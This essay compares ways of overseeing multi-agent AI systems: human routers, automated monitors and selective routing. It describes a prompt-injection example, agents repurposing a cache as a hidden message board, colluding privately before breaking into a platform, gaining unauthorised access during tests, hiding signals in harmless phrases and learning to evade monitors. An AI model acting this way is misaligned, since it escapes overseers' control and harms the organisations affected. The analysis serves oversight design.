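# Requiring AI agents to communicate only through a human

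## How agents can be connected, and where a person can stand

AI agents working on the same job can be required to communicate only through a human. When one agent has a question or a result for another, the message goes first to a person, who decides whether to pass it on and in what form. The common alternative is to let the agents write to each other directly while software monitors the messages. As a compromise, a person sees only selected messages. Agents act on what they read, so a mistake in one message can end up in the work of every agent downstream. A person in the middle has a chance to stop the mistake, but has to read every message.

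An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel plan, which a chatbot can write but an agent can carry out by checking the weather, buying the tickets and booking the hotel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop. The model chooses an action based on a history of what it has done and seen so far, and the action and the resulting observation are added to that history before the next choice.

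Messages from other agents also join that history. The sample code in *Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026) attaches each incoming message to the output of the last tool the agent used, under a label with the sender's name. The message then sits beside the test results and file contents the agent uses to decide its next step.

### Why several agents, and what they send

*Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives three reasons for splitting a job among agents. The first is to keep irrelevant text out of a model's working memory. An agent diagnosing a customer's technical problem does worse when it also has to read thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of order history, so a separate agent can look up the order and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The second is that agents can search in parallel and cover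 more ground. The third is to give each agent a narrower set of tools, because an agent with more than about twenty often picks the wrong one. Anthropic still advises starting with a single agent, which needs no router. In its tests, groups of agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens for equivalent tasks, and some teams spent months building elaborate arrangements before finding that better instructions to one agent worked just as well.

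When several agents work together, they send each other requests, findings, files and assignments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead agent's job was to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and exchanged the proof files through Git, which stores and merges versions of files.

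Agents can communicate through a shared database when one leaves a note there and another reads it. A rule that every exchange must pass through a person therefore has to cover shared databases and file stores, or the agents keep a direct channel that the person never sees. Agents sometimes find or build channels that nobody gave them, which are called unsanctioned channels. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart discovered that they could read each other's directory names in a software cache and began to use those names as a message board.

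### Hub-and-spoke and mesh

Suppose a housing charity wants a web page about heating in its town and uses three agents to make it. A research agent finds the figures, a writing agent drafts the page, and a publishing agent puts it online. A council table shows that 3.4 percent of homes have a heat pump. The research agent misreads it and reports 34 percent.

In a mesh, agents message each other directly, so the figure goes straight from the research agent to the writing agent. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, agents exchange messages only through one central party, so the figure has to go there first. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats such layouts as graphs, with agents as points and communication links as lines. Chains and trees are other common shapes, and many real systems are mixtures,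 such as a hub whose agents may also write to a few of their neighbours.

A hub needs far fewer links than a full mesh. In a full mesh of *n* agents, each agent is linked to the *n* − 1 others, and since every link joins two agents, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten agents have 45 links in a full mesh and 10 if each is linked only to a hub. For the 1,000 agents in Martin's experiment, a full mesh would have had 499,500 links and a hub 1,000. Communication is easier to inspect or cut off when there are fewer links.

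A hub reduces the number of channels, but the agents may still have just as much information to exchange. A message between two peers takes one step in a mesh and two steps through a hub. If the hub is a person, they must also read each message, so a question and its answer take two readings. An announcement to all nine other agents can be read once and sent to all of them. All the traffic that a mesh would have spread over 45 links now goes through one person, so messages may have to wait.

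Software companies sell both layouts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can start subagents that report back to a main agent, or a team whose members share a task list and write to each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends subagents when only the result matters, and teams when the agents need to discuss and challenge each other's findings. Agents may work better as subagents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined input and output, and have trouble when they work with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

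### Who or what sits at the hub

A hub can be a person, an AI agent or ordinary software, and arguments about hubs go wrong when they switch from one kind to another.

A human router is a person through whom every message between agents must go, and who can forward, change or stop it. An orchestrator is an AI agent in the same position that also assigns work and collects results. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing the work strategically). An orchestrator does both. A human router may handle only communication and leave the agents to divide up the work through messages that the router reads. An orchestrator also rewrites much of what it passes on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that the orchestrator becomes an information bottleneck, and that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. In its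 example, an agent checking security finds a flaw that affects the agent checking the software's architecture, and the orchestrator has to notice the connection and forward the finding.

A software gateway is a program that carries traffic according to fixed rules. In Martin's experiment, each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the only way out was through a gateway that passed requests to the shared files and database. Chen's code uses a simpler program, a hub that keeps an inbox for each agent. The hub checks that the recipient exists and delivers the text regardless of its content. Chen reasonably describes this as messaging between peers, since even "direct" messages between agents pass through some program. A connection is direct if nobody with judgement stands between the agents.

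An automated monitor is software, often an AI model, that checks agents' messages or actions and can flag or block them. It provides some judgement without involving a person. Martin's team had one monitor that checked every command and file edit before it was executed, and another that reviewed the agents' actions offline.

A person at the hub is not necessarily a human router. In an experiment in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), the instructions tell each agent that a user will forward its messages to another agent without seeing or modifying them. Every message nominally goes through a human, but this arrangement is no safer than connecting the agents directly.

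### What a router could do about the wrong figure

A person at the hub of the charity's three agents receives a message from the research agent that 34 percent of homes in the town have a heat pump. This person, the router, can pass the message on unchanged, block it so that the writing agent never receives it, or edit it, for example by changing 34 to 3.4. They can also annotate it by leaving the text alone and adding a remark, such as that the writing agent should check the figure against the council table. Or they can withhold it for a time, or from one recipient and not another, while the research agent answers a question.

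The router needs no knowledge to pass the message on, only a suspicion to hold it back, and the right number to correct it. A router who retypes figures can also introduce new mistakes.

Someone who knows the town might remember that heat pumps are rare there and be suspicious of the 34 percent figure. Anyone else would need the council table, which the message may well not include. When one Claude Code session writes to another, for instance, the recipient gets only the text of the message, not the sender's files or conversation history, as Anthropic explains in *Message your other Claude Code sessions*. A router who reads the same text sees the claim without the evidence. It would help a great deal if the charity told its research agent to quote the table row with every figure. Local knowledge wouldn't catch every error, though. If the agent had misread 3.4 as 4.3, the number would have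 looked ordinary, and only a comparison with the table could have exposed the mistake.

The router gets another chance to catch the mistake when the writing agent sends its draft to the publishing agent. The figure is now in a headline about a third of the town's homes, above a paragraph on what this means for the electricity grid. The stakes are easier to see because the page is about to go public, but the mistake is harder to spot. The router has a whole page to read, the council table is one more step away, and the surrounding text is consistent with the wrong number.

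### Routing messages and approving actions

People who oversee agents today often work at an approval gate, a point where an agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts, rather than routing messages. The charity might let its agents write to each other freely and require consent only when the publishing agent wants to put a page online. The person at that gate sees the page and the address where it would be published, and can refuse to publish it, but does not see the earlier message in which 3.4 became 34.

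A router, by contrast, can miss actions. An agent can delete files or spend money without messaging any other agent, and a person who reads only the messages between agents learns of it afterwards, if at all. Because the two roles can fail separately, evidence about people who approve actions applies only partly to people who route messages.

In Claude Code, letting a message in and letting the agent act on it are separate decisions. Anthropic announced direct messages between a user's separate sessions in *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). The receiving session can deliver a message, hold it for the user's approval, or refuse it. By default, most messages are delivered immediately, and the software holds one mainly when only one of the two sessions asks its user for permission before acting. The user then sees the sender's name and a preview, and if they don't answer within five minutes,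 the software normally drops the message. A message from another session never counts as the user's consent, so if the recipient needs permission for the requested action, the user gets a separate prompt.

### How a mistake gets past the reader

When the writing agent builds its headline on the research agent's 34 percent, the mistake has become a propagated error: a mistake by one agent that another agent takes as true and builds on. The natural measure of a router's success against such errors is the catch rate, the share of faulty or dangerous items that a reviewer stops. A router who stops six wrong messages out of ten has a catch rate of 60 percent. (The number is invented; measured rates vary with the task and the reviewer.)

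A second crossing adds less safety when the same person does both readings, because the readings are not independent. If they were, and each caught 60 percent of errors, only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) would get through both. But a router who accepted a figure of 34 percent in the morning has little reason to doubt it in the afternoon. The catch rate also leaves out false alarms, so a router who blocked every message would score 100 percent.

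Three further terms describe why a person who could catch an error lets it through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. For example, a router might believe a figure because it came from a system that is usually right. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. A reviewer may read the tenth message of the day properly but only glance at the two-hundredth. Rubber-stamping is approving items without examining them, which software can also do. Anthropic warns that an AI verifier will rubber-stamp another agent's work if its only instruction is to check whether the output is good. Claude Code's agent teams rubber-stamp plans by design. When a team member finishes a plan and asks the lead for approval, the software approves the request on arrival, without review by the lead. The member's edits and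 commands still have to pass the usual permission checks.

### People who already route by hand

Many people act as routers without calling it that. When they copy an answer from one AI tool and paste it into another, they can change the message on the way. Anthropic presents its messaging feature as a replacement for copying and pasting between terminals. Some people still choose to do it by hand. In *Why I Run Two AIs Against Each Other*, the operations engineer J.S_Falcon reports on a month of using Claude and Google's Gemini to check each other, "with myself as a human router carrying messages between them".

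A larger case comes from Tim Jackowski, who runs the systems of a Japanese calligraphy business with more than ten specialised AI roles. Every handoff between the roles goes through Jackowski. In *HMAS*, a self-published account written with one of those AI roles, Jackowski prefers this arrangement to direct contact between agents but also describes how it failed. One role put wrong claims into a specification for backups. The document then passed four reviewers, and by the fourth the claims had been cited three times and seemed like confirmed fact. This is one incident in one business, so it doesn't show how often such errors are caught. But it is a real example of what the heat-pump figure shows, in a system where a person handles every handoff. Jackowski proposes that the agent receiving a document check two or three of its factual claims before acting on it, a remedy that does not involve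 the person.

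## The case for a person in every exchange

Jackowski sends every handoff through a person and defends the practice for one business. The better-known figures with similar positions ask for less, such as a readable record of what agents do or a way to switch them off. The case for a person in every exchange therefore has to be built from arguments made for other purposes.

### How far the nearest allies go

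In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for the company's own models, for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft should guide models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Agents could meet both requirements and still message each other constantly.

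A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), made a fuller argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He wants companies to handle AI models as they already handle powerful employees who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. An off switch and a logging program would meet those two demands. Nadella doesn't ask for a person between agents, and recommends that models test and verify each other.

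In the Noema interview *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, describes agents that combine to solve a problem and may develop their own language for it, at which point people would no longer understand what the models were doing. "That's the limit, in my view," Schmidt says, and suggests pulling the plug. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 Schmidt again wanted somebody "with the hand on the plug". That person wouldn't need to read the agents' messages, however. Schmidt also predicts in the Noema interview that AI will end up checking AI, because monitoring is too hard for people alone.

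### Watching and stopping from one place

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticises human oversight as companies now practise it, but argues that somebody has to judge agents' work while it is under way, because reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch errors and no test before release can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. When several models plan, execute and evaluate, their exchanges can also obscure critical information before a person sees any output. A router reads those exchanges, so the charity's router sees the heat-pump figure as a single claim in a short message, before anyone has built a page around it.

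A human router can also contain a bad message by not forwarding it. If ten agents wrote to each other directly, a person would first have to find out which of the 45 links the message had travelled. Withholding messages won't halt an agent that already has its instructions, so a router would also need Nadella's off switch.

Software could also watch and hold messages, and much faster than a person. The reason to prefer a person is that a model watching other models may be no easier to understand than they are. Nadella calls the result "nested black boxes". If nobody can explain why the monitor let a message through, the company is trusting two systems it can't explain. Nadella's own answer is to limit what the model can reach and do with fixed controls outside it. But a person might notice that 34 percent is an odd figure for a small town, which fixed controls can't do.

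### Breaking the chain

Agents sometimes invent a tool that doesn't exist or misreport what a real one returned, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that the consequences cascade through later steps. In a mesh, an agent that announces a wrong figure to nine others puts it into all nine histories at once, whereas a human router can block the announcement before any of them receives it.

Because the human router is separate from the model, they may also doubt things that every agent in the group would accept. If the agents all run on the same model, they may share its blind spots, so a second agent's agreement adds little assurance. Nadella makes a related demand that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work.

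The chain can carry instructions as well as errors. Suppose an attacker wants the charity's list of donors and can't reach the publishing agent. The attacker can put up a web page about heating that includes a line telling AI systems to publish the list. The research agent can't publish anything itself, but it may read the page and copy the line into its message. The publishing agent may then treat the line as part of the job. A router is more likely to catch this than the heat-pump figure, since anyone who knows the job can see that a page about heating doesn't need a list of donors. But a careful attacker would make the request look more ordinary.

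### No private understandings

Agents with a private channel can agree on things their users would never accept, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On a smaller scale, an agent that writes code might ask the agent that tests it to overlook a failure. If the agents can communicate only through a person, that person sees the request and can pass on the code without it.

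Routing messages through a person also gives a reason to insist on ordinary language. Models compute with long lists of numbers, and reasoning that stays in that form instead of being put into words is called "neuralese". Nadella says that neuralese can't be an excuse for opaque reasoning. It might one day be quicker for agents to send each other such numbers than to write sentences. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement* quotes Schmidt telling a Harvard audience that, some years after computers reach general human ability, they would start talking to each other in a language people probably can't understand. A human router can't responsibly pass on a message that no person can read, so a strict rule would enforce Schmidt's limit on every message.

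Readable messages can still mislead. Two agents could settle on a harmless-looking phrase as a signal, and the router would forward it without suspecting anything. Restating every message in the router's own words would destroy many such signals, but it would take much longer and introduce new mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that an agent's account of its reasoning may not match what drove its actions, and Nadella concedes that a model's written reasoning isn't dependable evidence alone.

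### Someone who answers for the whole job

Nadella holds that a company can't outsource responsibility for what AI does on its behalf, whatever assurances the model's maker gives. Nadella repeated the insider-risk argument in Sydney in November, and *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) compares the problem with hiring. A brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions, and organisations have different people answer them. Neely complains that most companies that deploy AI answer both with a single click. Agents in a team may also each leave the checking to the others. A person relaying their messages would decide the question of authority for each one, and everyone would know afterwards whom to ask.

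The router is also the only person who has read every message. Some failures in groups of agents happen because one agent doesn't pass on what another needs, or the other doesn't ask. Each message may be correct, so a monitor that checks them one at a time has nothing to flag. In Anthropic's example, a router who knew what both agents were doing could have told one about the security flaw the other had found. A router has to follow the whole job to do this, and one who only reads each message as it arrives is mainly there to take the blame.

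### Christiano's amplification scheme

An older design from alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, puts a person at the centre of several AIs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call it Iterated Amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wanted to train AI for tasks too large for any person to perform or judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. An AI trained instead on a stand-in that is easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings if it pursues them hard enough.

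The paper's worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A person, *H*, can't settle the question directly but can split it into subquestions about how useful each design is, what each would cost in total and what could go wrong. *H* puts each subquestion to a copy of an AI assistant, *X*, reads the answers and combines them into a verdict. Combining them takes value judgements, for instance about how much extra cost a better service is worth. The transcript of the session, (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*), runs from the original question through *k* subquestions and their answers to the final answer. The paper writes *Amplify*ᴴ(*X*) for the person and the copies working together.

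Training then teaches *X* to give the answers of *Amplify*ᴴ(*X*) on its own. Later sessions use copies of the improved *X*, so the person and the copies together can answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns from those answers. At first *X* answers at random and the person does all the real work, but later the person mostly coordinates. To save the person time, a second model, *H*′, learns from the transcripts how *H* splits questions and combines answers, then generates the examples that *X* learns from.

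In the paper's experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm and tried five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. *X* learned all five, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the algorithm for each problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world problems. Their main reason for optimism is that human organisations often do much better than individuals.

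The layout resembles human routing because the copies of *X* work separately and send their answers to *H*. But *H* writes the questions and teaches *X* what a good answer looks like, while a human router mostly reads what agents have written to each other in order to catch trouble. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the copies have no conflicting interests, because they are trained only to solve the problem in front of them. Someone who worries about private coordination can't make that assumption.

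The person in the scheme also leaves once training ends. The model *X* then answers alone and may use a method quite unlike the person's. Even during training, an actual human needn't take part every time, according to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The overview also describes a variant with a safety check, in which the person and the model together inspect the model whenever it changes. This check applies to the model during training and doesn't cover the messages of a working team.

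Slowness also matters much less in amplification, whereas a human router would delay every job. The person and the copies need to outperform a single copy only slightly, because *X* retains what it learns from them. The scheme lends some support to the idea that a person can get better work out of several AIs than one AI produces alone, but it gives no evidence that the person would notice a bad message.

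### What has to be true

A human router can stop a bad message only if the message reaches them and they read it, understand what is wrong with it and have the authority to hold it. The chance of stopping it is therefore the product of the chances of meeting each condition, given the ones before it. If each chance were nine in ten, the router would stop about two-thirds of bad messages (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows why the arrangement shouldn't be judged by its best part.

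The simplest condition is that the person reads the messages, and it may be the hardest to keep meeting. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce plans, tool calls and exchanges faster than people can meaningfully review them. A person who forwards messages without reading them is like the user in *The Collaboration Gap*, whose presence between the agents changed nothing.

Understanding requires much more. Mitchell and colleagues say an overseer has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's goals, plan and past actions. They add that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop". The charity's router would therefore need access to the council table. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs, so a router may understand the work less well in the twelfth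 month than in the first.

The law already provides for some of the authority this role needs. The European Union's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to intervene and to reverse, override or disregard their output. A person who relays messages between AI agents needs the same powers over those messages. They also need an employer who accepts the delays this causes, because someone who has to justify every held message to an impatient manager will soon hold fewer.

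The last condition is that agents can't bypass the router. Nadella borrows an idea that has been part of information security since the 1970s, which is that a program must not be able to reach whatever enforces its permissions. By that standard, the system itself has to block every other route between agents, because instructions to send everything through the router aren't enough. Those routes include ones that don't look like channels, such as the cache that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

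## The case for direct communication under automated monitoring

A company that wants every message to pass through a person must first put its agents in a closed environment, so that messages have no other route. Supporters of direct communication would use the same closed environment but let the agents inside it write to each other freely. Software checks what the agents do and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Much of the public evidence for this arrangement comes from Anthropic, which runs such teams of agents itself and sells the models they use.

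### Limiting what agents can reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to consider a year earlier.

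A person who reads messages makes a failure less likely, while a limit on access reduces the damage even if nobody notices the bad message. If the charity's publishing agent can't open the list of donors, it can't follow an attacker's instruction to publish the list.

Access limits also guard against harm that never appears in a message. An engineering post from Anthropic describes an agent that accidentally shut down every running copy of bash, a command-line program, including the one that kept the agent running. The agent did this with a command, so a person relaying messages would have had nothing to read.

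Developers can put strong barriers around an agent. The news site Forkast reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Six mechanisms isolate it, and two of them should hold even if the agent gains full control of the simulated computer. Isolation also means that fewer actions need a person's consent, because most of them can't reach anything important. Forkast reports that a sandbox in Claude Code cut permission requests by 84 percent.

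Someone still has to think of the limits in advance. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often ones nobody thought to prohibit. Supporters therefore also want a monitor to watch what agents do within the limits.

### Speed, and agents that correct each other

If 999 agents each wrote one note an hour, a human router would receive a note every 3.6 seconds, day and night. A company can run as many copies of an automated monitor as the traffic requires, and they don't get tired.

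Anthropic ran into the limits of human review in a related job, vetting the simulated tasks used to train its models. Software flagged suspect tasks, and a person had to decide on each one. By spring 2026, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), faults were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. It froze changes to those tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

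Supporters also expect agents to catch each other's mistakes, and they can point to a team of Claude agents that worked on a long mathematical proof in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes an agent that had planned part of the argument around a false claim about the denominators in certain series. After another agent pointed out the mistake, the first worked through a counterexample, agreed, and dropped its plan, but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true. A day later, an agent found that another had marked a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) as a few days' work, although its proof depended on a theorem expected to take months.

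Few human routers could have caught either mistake, since doing so required advanced number theory. The agents also usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they illustrate what agents can do for each other but don't measure how often they do it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

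According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when the exponent *n* is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising such a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. Claude agents have now done this twice, communicating directly both times.

Anthropic published the earlier proof in September 2026, after a run from 7 to 17 August. Anthropic reports that in the first attempts the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the company moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts were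 ready to work on. The agents also learned of results quickly. On the fifth evening, three of them noticed within 25 seconds of each other that the platform had marked a major theorem as proved.

The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

In the November run, which Martin describes, no human steered the agents. Anthropic gave one lead agent and 999 helpers a list of 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones towards it. It also gave them the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had already proved. The lead assigned the work, and Anthropic told the helpers to ask the lead about any unclear task. Beyond that, the agents organised themselves. Software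 sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

Every agent had its own virtual machine. When Anthropic tried running 100 agents on one computer, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, storage or processing power ran out. Each agent proved a statement on its own copy of the files and then submitted the proof to the shared version, where a grader checked it.

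The team used several layers of safeguards. No sandbox had internet access. One of the team's two monitors was a classifier, a program that screened actions in advance and sorted them into acceptable and suspect. The agents left notes for each other in a shared database by typing commands, so the classifier checked each note before it was entered. It therefore checked messages at about the same point as a human router would have.

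| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Human direction | Occasional priorities | None |
| Shared workspace | Prove2Me | General-purpose database and Git |
| Starting material | Public mathematics libraries and the goal | Public library, goal, 59 milestones, definitions, sketch, 47 proved lemmas |
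| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the models produced | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The November team was about nine times as fast, but the comparison can't show how much of the speedup came from removing the researcher. The team also had a newer model, many more agents, different tools and part of the work already done. The milestones may have helped as much as the lemmas, because the August team had to work out for itself how to divide the proof. To isolate the researcher's effect, Anthropic would have to run the same team twice from the same starting point, once with a person giving directions and once without.

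Even that experiment wouldn't test a human router. Peng gave the August agents directions but didn't relay their work, which they exchanged through Prove2Me without waiting for anyone. The two runs show that large teams can finish a very hard job while communicating directly. They don't measure how many errors a router would have caught or how many hours routing would have added.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

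Suppose the council in the charity's town has an agent that answers questions about housing. The charity's research agent could ask it for the share of homes with a heat pump instead of reading a table. Each organisation might want its own person to check both the question and the answer, which would mean four readings for a simple exchange.

Google launched Agent2Agent, a standard for direct communication between AI agents, in April 2025. When it handed the standard to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects, Google said it had wanted to break down the silos between agents. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which lists the standard among its projects. The organisations don't have to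 show each other how their agents work inside, according to the foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)*.

The standard's first stable version came out in March 2026 and added signed cards, which let an agent check who issued a card before relying on it. The Linux Foundation reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Salesforce. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and data.

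The Agentic AI Foundation describes the exchanges as structured and observable, which should make them easier for software to monitor. But a common format doesn't make their content true. The council's agent could misread the table and send 34 percent in a valid message with a genuine signature. The number of supporters is a sign that companies want their agents to trade tasks directly, but not evidence that they can do so safely.

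### Most work has no proof checker

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a wrong message could waste the Fermat agents' time but couldn't put an error into the finished proof. Human readers can miss errors. After Wiles presented a first version of his proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap.

The charity has no tool like Lean to check its web page. Even Lean checks only that a proof establishes a given statement, so someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Nobody can write "this page is accurate and useful to residents" in a form that a program could test.

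A supporter could reply that parts of ordinary work can be made checkable. If the research agent had to attach the source table row to every figure, a simple program could compare the two and reject the 34 percent figure. This would catch misread numbers, but not a badly chosen table or a misleading headline. The failed attempts before the August run also suggest that a perfect checker isn't enough, since those agents had Lean and still lost track of what they were doing.

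### What monitors miss

Forkast reports that when Anthropic let a classifier approve Claude Code's actions in place of the user, the classifier blocked about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and let through about 17 percent of "overeager" ones, in which the agent went further than it should have. A person would not necessarily have stopped more of the overeager actions.

Isolating AI agents can also fail. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, when it needed several. It has since added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and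 alerts a person.

Automated review can cover far more transcripts than people can, but it can also find incidents late. Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident among them, seven months after it occurred in January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to do the same. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

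Tests before release also gave no warning that the models might behave this badly, and Anthropic expects monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance. People can also dismiss a monitor's correct warnings. In some cases, Anthropic's reviewers mistook warnings about flawed training tasks for false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

The November proof was probably easy to monitor. Anthropic advises outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved, because agents that can't complete a task often look for ways around it. The Fermat agents were working on a theorem that an earlier team had already proved in Lean, and they had no internet connection to misuse.

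### Shared blind spots

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may find their mistakes convincing. In the July incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access. When the models found evidence that the systems were real, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. Such a monitor, given the same description of the task, might accept the same interpretation. This is a conjecture, but it is the main reason to doubt that more monitors of the same kind would add much safety.

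Suppose two monitors each miss 17 percent of bad actions. If their misses were independent, only about 3 percent would get past both (0.17²). If they missed exactly the same actions, 17 percent would. In general, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share each one misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, about 10 percent would get past both.

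The August run is some evidence against the pessimistic end of that range, because the agents corrected each other even though they all used one model. A copy that hasn't spent hours on a plan isn't committed to it and may see a mistake that its author missed. Copies are less likely to correct something the model learned wrongly in training, because they all learned it. In mathematics, Lean would eventually reject a proof that relied on such an error.

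Training can also create blind spots. If a company penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to reduce that incentive.

A company could choose a monitor from a different developer, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. It could also add simpler software that doesn't use a language model. A claim that the internet is a simulation would have no effect on a program that searches for web addresses, but that program also couldn't detect that 34 percent is a surprising figure for heat pumps.

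## The case for routing only selected messages to a person

Someone who knows the charity's town might question a figure that every monitor accepts, but nobody can read everything a large team of agents writes. Supporters of selective routing therefore want software to carry most messages and a person to see only those that could lead to something irreversible or costly, that leave the organisation, or that concern a situation new to the agents.

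### Why reading less might catch more

A company can add agents much faster than it can add people to check them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that using agents to write more code doesn't increase the company's capacity to review it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that human judgement is becoming the scarce resource in software development, and that people should review only cases that are contested, have serious consequences or need authority the agents lack. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), routine requests also use up attention that reviewers will need for a dangerous one.

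If that is right, selective routing could be safer as well as cheaper. Let *a* be the share of bad messages caught by a person who reads every message, *s* the share of bad messages that the software selects, and *c* the share of those selected bad messages that a person catches when reading only the selection. Selective routing stops more bad messages when *s* × *c* is greater than *a*. As an invented example, suppose an overloaded person who reads everything catches 30 percent of bad messages, while a person with fewer to read catches 80 percent. If the software selects half of the bad messages, selective routing stops 40 percent of them (0.5 × 0.8), which is more than 30 percent. If it selects only a quarter, selective routing stops 20 percent, which is less. The case for selective routing therefore depends on how well the software selects messages as much as on how well the person reviews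 them.

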